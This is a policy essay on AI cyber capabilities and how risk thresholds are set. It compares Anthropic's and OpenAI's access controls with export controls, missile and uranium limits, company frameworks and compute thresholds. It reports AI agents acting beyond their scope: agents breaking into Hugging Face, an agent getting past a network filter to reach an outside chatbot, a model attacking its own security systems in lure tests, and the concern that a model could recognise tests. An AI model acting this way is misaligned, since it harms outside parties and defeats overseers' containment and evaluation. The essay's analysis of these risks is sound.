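Filters work best when harmful requests look different from harmless ones. In cybersecurity the two often look the same, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. This makes cyber capabilities the hardest to sort by their effects.

### Where attacker and defender part ways

Suppose a bank's security team and a criminal gang both examine the bank's payment program. Each reads or probes the code for a flaw, then triggers the flaw to confirm it is real. Each then needs to know whether an outsider could use it to do serious damage. The most convincing way to find out is to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not.

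Their work differs only after this point. The bank fixes the code, tests the fix and installs it on every machine. The gang makes its exploit reliable, gets into the bank's network and moves from one computer to another until it reaches something worth stealing.

Some defenders take many more of the gang's steps. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A tester does nearly everything the gang does except steal, and the main difference is the client's consent, which the code doesn't show.

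When Anthropic began monitoring its Mythos Preview model for cyber misuse in April 2026, it divided requests into three groups. "Prohibited use" covers work that hardly anyone needs for an honest purpose, such as writing computer worms. "High risk dual use" includes developing exploits, and "dual use" includes finding flaws. The groups rank requests by how often they are innocent and how much harm they could do. They do not separate attack from defence, because a bank protecting its own program needs to find flaws and may need to write an exploit.

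### An export control that caught the defenders

Governments had already tried to define the attacker's tools in law. About 40 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added controls on "intrusion software" because European companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

The definition of intrusion software was based on technical properties. The software had to be designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal running so that the program would follow outside instructions. The controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technical know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

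An exploit can fit this definition no matter who writes it. Suppose a researcher in London finds a flaw in an American company's browser, writes a demonstration and emails the company an explanation. Read literally, the rule could treat that email as an export of controlled technology, and the researcher might have to wait for a licence while the flaw stayed open.

The US Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Security companies complained that they would need licences for ordinary work, such as sharing test tools with their own staff abroad. The department did not adopt the draft, and American negotiators went back to the other members to change the wording.

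In December 2017 the members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on know-how. Both exemptions apply only when the information goes to people responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix, so they depend on who receives it and why. The London researcher can now write to the browser company without a licence, but could still need one to send the same explanation to a foreign spyware firm.

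The negotiators therefore kept a technical definition to identify what deserves attention, and used purpose and recipient to exempt defenders. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines its schedules with permitted purposes. But the Wassenaar members took four years to correct a few lines of text, and the United States did not publish its own version of the rules until October 2021.

### A simulated attack with nobody defending

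AI models' cyber abilities have been changing much faster than that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

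In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of their twenty attempts between them, the newer one would account for at least six of those nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had never finished it.

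AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Nobody can say by how much, because Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, even with a tight limit on how much computing it could use.

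The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Anthropic reports that in one outside test, the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

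The offence-defence balance depends on what happens when both sides use the technology, but AISI measured only one side. This seriously limits how well its results can show who benefits. AISI is now adding active defences to its tests.

### Mythos Preview and the choice of customers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that would use it for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

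Anthropic says in a footnote to the model's system card that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. The company acted on a capability it had measured, but no formal threshold required it to. That was arguably a good decision, though it was left to the company's discretion, and a competitor with the same test results could have released its model to everyone.

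Anthropic left the dangerous skill in the model because the same skill was useful. It relied on having chosen its partners carefully, and did not block their requests to the model, even those its monitoring flagged.

In June Anthropic took the same approach with Mythos 5. The public version, Fable 5, blocks high-risk cyber work, but Anthropic lifts those safeguards for a few vetted partner organisations. Testing only the underlying model would show no difference between the two versions.

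A week before that release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company knew of no developer that yet had safeguards robust enough for general access. It described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge. Fable 5's overly strict filters suggest that Anthropic prioritised strength over precision at first.

By October 2026 Anthropic had turned the choice of partners into an application process, which it describes in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

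| Security work | Who can use Anthropic's models for it |
|---|---|
| Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own code, patching known problems | Any user |
| Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Verified individuals and organisations |
| Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Approved organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Authorised break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations approved in collaboration with the US government, up to 25 users each |
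| Extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage | Nobody |

The rows follow the steps that attackers and defenders share, and fewer users are permitted at each successive step. So Anthropic still sorts activities, but mostly to decide how much it needs to know about the person asking. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a public record of flaws it has reported. Neither shows the firm's intentions, but a criminal would find them hard to fake.

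An independent researcher cannot get beyond the second row, however good their record. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

Deciding who counts as a defender can also be political. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that NATO had received access to Mythos Preview. Russia, which objects to military alliances near its borders, would probably not consider NATO a defender.

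### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI used its formal process, under which it had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. That level covers models that can write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the company's first model at that level, mainly because Astra could do such work across many hardened systems without a person guiding each step.

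Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it combine unknown flaws to break through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

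OpenAI is reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers. The same discovery was therefore evidence of a critical danger and also contributed to the security of a very widely used program.

The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, which it designed largely to sort users and requests. OpenAI would allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of testers, then for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It would apply stricter refusals to accounts it judged to be higher risk. The company warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

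When OpenAI tested attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of getting past the model at least once. Separate filters and account monitoring might still catch the attacker, but that risk is one reason to vet the people who get the fewest restrictions.

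OpenAI also had to address the risk that the model might attack something without being asked, which vetting users does not reduce. In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself was the user, and the purpose was to measure risk.

OpenAI then built tests designed to lure a model into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that had learned to recognise the tests would get the same score.

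The Hugging Face incident is the best argument for keeping a capability threshold in cybersecurity, even though attack and defence share many skills. A model that can break into hardened systems needs containment while its developer is still testing it, before there are any customers to vet.

### Who gains when both sides have the model

Restricting access makes sense only if it helps defenders more than it holds them back. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. In its models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growth in investment favours the attacker when both sides' investments are low and the defender when they are high.

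A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A program has 20 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
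|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

If better AI raises both sides from 1% to 10%, the attacker gains, but if it raises both from 90% to 99%, the defender gains. Nobody knows where real software falls in this table. Human reviewers missed the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, which suggests that searchers on both sides used to miss a great deal. If so, sudden general access to a much better model could have favoured attackers before it favoured defenders.

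The case for letting defenders go first is that it can leave attackers with fewer usable flaws. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, and a new model raises that to 50%. If only the defender gets the model, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw falls from 85% to 64%. If both get it, that chance rises to 99.7%.

The advantage may not last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on AISI's 32-step network.

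*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a September report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended considering this kind of phased release. Withers thought AI would tend to favour defenders slightly for the time being, because it helps them monitor large networks and respond quickly. But he identified three developments that could reverse this: the rising cost of running the best models, full automation of attacks, and unreliable AI, which attackers can tolerate more easily than defenders. Evidence from 2026 bears on all three.

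AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt on its networks. At Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview, that many tokens cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many of them the model writes. A defender who wanted to test 1,000 such networks once would pay $2.5 million to $12.5 million, while an attacker could choose just one. AISI found that results were still improving at the token limit, which supports Withers's concern that whoever spends more on a single target will find more. However, he also notes that the price of a given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year. Anthropic also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits.

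Withers called it speculative that an AI could carry out a whole attack by itself. Seven months later, Mythos Preview had done so on an undefended network. This has removed one reason to think defenders still had the advantage.

A model that fails seven times out of ten may still be good enough for an attacker who loses little by trying again, but it is too unreliable for a defender to let it change a hospital's software. Higher success rates narrow this gap, although the Hugging Face incident shows that a more capable system can also do more damage when it goes wrong.

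Withers also argues that complex software may contain an almost inexhaustible supply of flaws, which would be a problem for the simple model. If there were 2,000 flaws instead of 20 and each side found 99% of them, the attacker would still have about 20 to use. The attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw would not fall back to 18% until each side found 99.99%.

But attackers and defenders may find the same flaws, which would help defenders. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview had to write exploits for the Firefox browser, starting from 50 groups of known crashes. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever group it started from. Anthropic also suspects that a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, picked out the same two flaws but could not exploit them. If models generally agree on which flaws are worth using, a defender who goes first with the best model can fix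 most of the flaws an attacker would choose. The test is only partial evidence, because the model chose among known crashes instead of searching new code.

### The time between finding and fixing

In reality nobody repairs flaws immediately. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That count doesn't show how much safer the software has become, because it measures discoveries, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws. The company has since shifted some of its support to securing open-source software, including work on patches, for which it offers $35 million in credits in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

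Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Withers reports that they typically need days or weeks to work backwards from a patch to an exploit, and that AI could shorten this. Suppose that every 10 days, half of the machines still unpatched install the patch. Cutting the time to write an exploit from 10 days to one would then raise the share of machines still exposed from 50% to 93%. Installing patches automatically would help, but it risks spreading a faulty update to many machines at once, as the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

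Whether a model that finds software flaws makes people safer therefore depends a good deal on how quickly hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers update their software, and they have no say in how the model works. A country that updates its systems within hours could gain from a release that harms a country that takes months.

The same difference in speed matters between military rivals. Cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Withers attributes partly to the months that sophisticated attacks take to prepare. If AI cut preparation time to days, a state could time such an attack to support a military first strike.

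Better defence can also encourage an adversary to attack sooner. Suppose North has a secret way into the network that controls South's air defences, and South has just received a model that will probably find and close it within a month. South has no aggressive plans and uses the model only for defence. But if North thinks war is likely anyway, it now has a reason to attack before the month is over.

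## Whether fixed limits last: treaties, company frameworks and statutes

Software changes faster than the rules about it, as the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software showed. Limits on missiles and uranium have a longer history, including what happened when a government had a reason to want a different limit.

### Three kilometres per second

The ABM Treaty limited defences against strategic missiles, the long-range weapons each superpower relied on for retaliation. It allowed theatre defences, which protect troops or a region from shorter-range missiles, as long as neither side gave them the ability to stop strategic missiles or tested them in that role. But the treaty did not set a precise boundary between the two kinds of defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the offensive arms agreement of the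 same year covered a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km. By that standard, any defence against missiles with a longer range could fall under the treaty.

By the 1990s that reading had become awkward. Iraq had fired dozens of Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States wanted better theatre defences. China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 km and a top speed of about 5 km per second, while modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 km per second. A defence that could stop the Chinese missile might also stop some Russian strategic ones.

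The Clinton administration first proposed to count an interceptor as strategic only if it had demonstrated it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. Russia wanted a limit of 3 km per second for both the target and the interceptor. It also wanted to count systems that might work against its missiles, even if no test had demonstrated that ability. The US Army's main new interceptor flew at about 2.8 km per second and would have met Russia's limit, but two designs that the Navy was considering flew at more than 4 km per second. The United States refused to apply the limit to all its systems.

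The two sides compromised in September 1997 in two texts from the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled questions about the treaty. The *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower interceptors, and the *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones.

| | Interceptor speed up to 3 km/s | Interceptor speed above 3 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
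| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptors based in space | Treated as faster than 3 km/s | Banned |
| Who decides whether the system complies | Nobody needs to, if tests stay within the limits | Each country, for its own systems |

The figure of 3 km per second therefore separated two sets of rules, though some American critics mistook it for a speed limit.

The governments agreed to measure what happened in tests, and to help each other do so. Each would give notice of the place, date and type of interceptor before firing at a ballistic target, and would report the highest speed its interceptors had reached. This made the rule fairly easy to check, but a test shows only what a system has done so far. Critics pointed out that an interceptor that works against a target at 5 km per second does not suddenly stop working above that speed. If a radar detects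 a warhead 500 km away, the defence has 100 seconds to respond at 5 km per second and 71 seconds at 7 km per second, which makes interception harder but perhaps not impossible.

The second statement also included a promise not to deploy theatre defences that posed a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces. The original treaty was stricter, since it prohibited giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile. Suppose the United States had 100 interceptors, each with a 10% chance of stopping a strategic warhead. Against an attack by 1,000 warheads they would stop about ten, which seems too few to be a threat. But if an American first strike had left Russia with 20 warheads, the defence could fire five interceptors at each and stop about eight. Whether the threat is realistic therefore depends on whether one assumes that the United States attacks first, which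 was Russia's original concern.

All six main American theatre programmes could continue under the agreements, much as the delegates at Geneva in 1932 had found categories that spared their own forces. Other American critics feared instead that the Pentagon would weaken its designs to avoid arguments with Moscow.

Neither fear came true, because the agreements never took effect. The Clinton administration held them back from the Senate until Russia's parliament approved START II, and the Senate had still not approved them when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Nobody broke the 1997 rules, but their boundary between permitted and banned defences had no further use once one government wanted the banned kind.

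### Missiles and the Reaper drone

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven countries announced in 1987, has lasted much longer. Its members, now 35, agree to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Members chose these limits because they took 500 kg as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km as the shortest distance for a strategic strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021).

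The definitions in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) close some obvious loopholes. Range is the furthest that a fully fuelled vehicle could fly one way, whatever limits its operator accepts. A drone that could fly 1,000 km therefore has a range of 1,000 km, even if its radio link reaches only 200 km. Governments also have to consider that a missile can carry less weight further, or more weight a shorter distance. A missile advertised as carrying 400 kg for 400 km exceeds the limit if it could carry 500 kg for 310 km.

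An exporting government can check all this from the design, but no other member can veto its decision, and the regime has no penalties of its own. Even so, the Arms Control Association reports that people credit the regime with slowing or stopping several missile programmes, including the Condor II programme of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, which are not members, kept developing their own missiles.

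In 1993, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime extended its rule on nuclear-capable missiles to cover missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons. These weapons can be much lighter than a nuclear warhead, so many more vehicles could carry them. Exporters now had to judge what a buyer intended as well as what the missile could do.

Large drones caused the next dispute. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km, so the regime treats it like a ballistic missile. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), Christopher Ford, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for the policy, considered this badly out of date. He argued that slow drones were of little use for delivering nuclear weapons, and that refusing to sell them left the market to less careful suppliers. More broadly, he argued that any rule based on fixed technical parameters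 will become outdated. For this reason, he wrote, the State Department was trying to define irresponsible behaviour in cyberspace by its effects.

In 2018 the United States proposed looser rules for drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour. The MTCR changes its rules only by consensus, and its members did not reach one in more than two years of meetings. In July 2020 the United States adopted the looser rules on its own. Ford maintained that this was consistent with the regime, because a government can overcome a presumption.

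The 800 km rule was the main American exception for five years. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way to selling more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. An American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* gave a commercial reason, saying the United States would become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

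Ford's argument about the danger was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service cites two RAND reports that played down the risk of drones spreading nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It is also sensible to consider speed, which the original definition left out. But the government that changed the limit also had drones to sell. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later justify one for conventionally armed missiles. His warning now looks fair. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the 2025 change modest and argues that selling faster and more lethal American missiles and drones to chosen countries should be "part of the solution".

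The figures of 500 kg and 300 km were still in the regime's annex in March 2024. They have lasted because one of the most important exporters found a way around them, and so did not need anyone else to agree to change them.

### Uranium at 20 percent

Enrichment limits are easier to justify mathematically. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons designers usually want about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above.

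A plant that has enriched uranium to 20% uranium-235 has already removed most of the uranium-238 it must remove to reach 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 20%, the plant has to remove about 965 of the uranium-238 atoms, leaving 28. To reach 90%, it has to remove about 27 more.

The effort is not exactly proportional to the atoms removed. Engineers measure it in separative work units, using a value function for uranium with a fraction *x* of uranium-235:

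*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The work needed is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the starting material, with each value multiplied by that material's mass in kilograms. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making 1 kg of 90% uranium takes about 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 units of work. The last column below is for a hypothetical plant that can do 5,000 units a year.

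| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of work already done | Time to make 25 kg at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 units | 0% | 12 months |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 69 units | 64% | 4 months |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 units | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 units | 98% | 8 days |

These times don't include rearranging the centrifuges or building the bomb. Even so, a country has done nine-tenths of the enrichment work when it reaches the IAEA's boundary, so it can stay just below that boundary and still be close to weapons-grade material.

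The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67% for 15 years. It also limited the enriched stockpile to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes 27 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, so the permitted stockpile was enough for less than 8 kg. Without the stockpile limit, Iran could have complied with the enrichment limit and still accumulated enough uranium for many bombs.

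Iran argued that it had a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and had earlier said it needed 20% uranium for a research reactor in Tehran. Although its aims were disputed, the measurements were mostly accepted. IAEA inspectors could take samples and weigh the stock, and repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the limits. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement anyway and restored sanctions. Iran exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit in July 2019, then began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

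Of the three limits, the one in the Iran nuclear deal had the best measurements and the clearest technical reasoning, but these did not give Iran or the United States a reason to keep to the deal. Inspectors could see the limit failing, and their measurements gave other governments years of warning.

The arithmetic also suggests that if a developer sets its AI threshold at a model that can complete a whole attack by itself, most of the progress towards that ability may come before the threshold, though there is no equation like the one for uranium to calculate how much.

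### When a competitor goes first

A company can change its safety framework without asking any other company, so its limits should be easier to change than a treaty's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

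An earlier version of Anthropic's policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

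Schelling's game of surprise attack can describe the companies' problem. Suppose two developers each value a joint pause at 1. Continuing while the other pauses is worth *h*, pausing alone is worth −*h*, and if both continue each gets 0. As in the original game, pausing is the better choice only if the chance that the other will continue is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.3, a company should pause as long as it puts that chance below 70%. If *h* is 0.8, the threshold falls to 20%. So as a lead in AI becomes more valuable, an unconditional promise to pause becomes harder to keep, even for a company that would prefer everyone to stop. The game leaves out the public, who may lose a great deal when both companies continue.

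Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think this kind of reasoning is itself a danger. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) discusses risk thresholds, meaning how much harm a society will tolerate, rather than what a model can do. It draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much is acceptable. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people already accept in daily life.

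They argue that AI developers have taken over both jobs. The developers cite a race with China to justify adopting AI quickly, including in the armed forces, and they decide for themselves what risk is worth taking. They also borrow terms such as "safety case" from engineering without the numbers that normally go with them. The result is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a country that lowers its standards to stay ahead of its rival gets unreliable military systems that the rival can exploit.

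Khlaaf and Myers West draw a useful comparison with ordinary safety engineering, which grades a protective system by how often it fails when needed. The lowest of the four grades they list allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and the highest at most 0.01%. Astra's failure rate of 8.5% in OpenAI's tests of forbidden cyber requests would narrowly earn the lowest grade. The comparison is rough, because the tests were deliberate attacks and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals.

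Developers answer that they lack the long records of failures behind the numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power, and that one company's caution may protect nobody if a competitor sells the same capability. The first answer is a good reason for caution about numerical limits, but not for letting the companies choose them. The second depends on whether one company's restraint affects what the others do. It may often be right, but companies can use it to excuse almost any relaxation of their limits, since there is nearly always a less careful competitor.

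Khlaaf and Myers West are weaker on capabilities, which they tend to dismiss as speculative. Their paper came out before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The rewrite is better evidence for their main argument than most of what they had at the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some training later in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, although it had dropped its pledge six months earlier. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models use tools. The *Wall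 Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses are evidence against the view that competition always stops companies from holding back. They cost money, and the companies didn't wait for every rival to agree. But several were short, and in each case the company decided for itself when to stop and restart. Most also followed failures in the companies' own systems. A company whose agents attack outsiders has strong reasons to stop them, including lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It has less reason to stop when the danger is that a customer might misuse a model that works as intended. The 2026 pauses don't show how a company would act if it had to choose between keeping to a threshold for customer misuse and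 keeping its place in the market.

### Counting operations

Legislators have mostly counted the computing used to train a model instead of measuring its capability. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets) per token of training text. For example, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

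A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Suppose it has 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. They will reach 10^25 operations in about 10 days and 10^26 in about 96 days. The developer can make this estimate before training starts, which is an advantage over a test that needs a finished model. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the training run can also make a reasonable estimate.

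The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 200-billion-parameter model would just exceed that threshold, but it would use only about an eighth of the 10^26 operations specified in California's SB 53. Michelle Lopes Maldonado compares these laws with those of other American states in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an opinion piece for the Center for Data Innovation. Developers in the EU can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California has no such exception in her account, but it applies its strictest rules only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million.

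New York's original RAISE Act instead set a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's output). In March 2026 the state replaced those provisions with California's language. Illinois has adopted a matching definition, and a draft federal bill contains one too.

A revenue test spares small companies the cost of audits and reports, but revenue reveals little about how dangerous a model is. Suppose two companies each train the same model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One earns $600 million a year, and the other, a startup funded by investors, earns $50 million. Only the first faces California's strictest rules, although a thief or a terrorist could do just as much harm with the second company's model.

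Maldonado thinks the numbers never had a strong technical basis. The Biden administration introduced 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a category meant for a few exceptional models would come to include many ordinary ones.

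Dangerous models can also fall below a fixed computing threshold. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, and will soon fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 as well. Distillation can reduce the computing needed even faster. A count of training operations also misses the computing that newer reasoning models use to answer each question, which is much of their total.

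Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a capability-based definition that a federal centre would update regularly. She points out that the European Commission can already amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, whereas California requires only an annual reassessment. The Commission does not face the kind of consensus requirement that blocked the American proposal on drones, but this also makes its threshold easier to loosen.

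Her other template is the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. That keeps the category small, but it identifies new models better than dangerous ones. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is still dangerous after a more capable one comes out. A definition based on fixed capabilities would avoid this problem, but regulators would then have the same trouble measuring capabilities as Anthropic had with Mythos 5. It may be better to keep a computing threshold as a first filter that is easy to apply and test the models above it, while accepting that someone has to look for dangerous models below it.

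### What one developer's restraint can buy

A threshold binds only the developers who adopt it or whose governments impose it. Open-weight models make this limitation more serious. They took 14 or 15 months to match GPT-3 and DALL·E, but may now follow closed models faster. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. The two figures measure different things, but the newer one suggests that a company cannot count on a year's head start.

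Suppose a company restricts access to a new model that can find software flaws, and hospitals and other defenders, working at a steady pace, need a year to repair them. They will finish in time if an equivalent open model appears after 15 months, but if it appears after three months, they will have repaired only a quarter of the flaws.

An average lag can also mislead, because the lag may differ between abilities. Developers of open models may leave dangerous biology out of the training data, so that their models catch up on mathematics long before pathogens. Distillation may shorten the gap for other skills. A company deciding how long its restraint will matter needs to know the lag for the ability it is worried about.

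An open-weight release could trigger the clauses about competitors. Suppose an unprotected open model gives a novice a 10% chance of completing a dangerous procedure, and a company's better model would give the same novice a 30% chance without filters. The open model has made the world more dangerous, but removing the company's filters would still triple the novice's chance. The case for relaxing safeguards is strong only if the two models are about equally good at the dangerous task, which general benchmarks cannot establish.

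The United States could tighten its drone policy again for future sales, and Iran could dilute its enriched uranium, but nobody can take back published model weights. A legislature that wants a threshold to cover open models therefore has to apply it before publication, and a developer in another country may not be subject to its laws.

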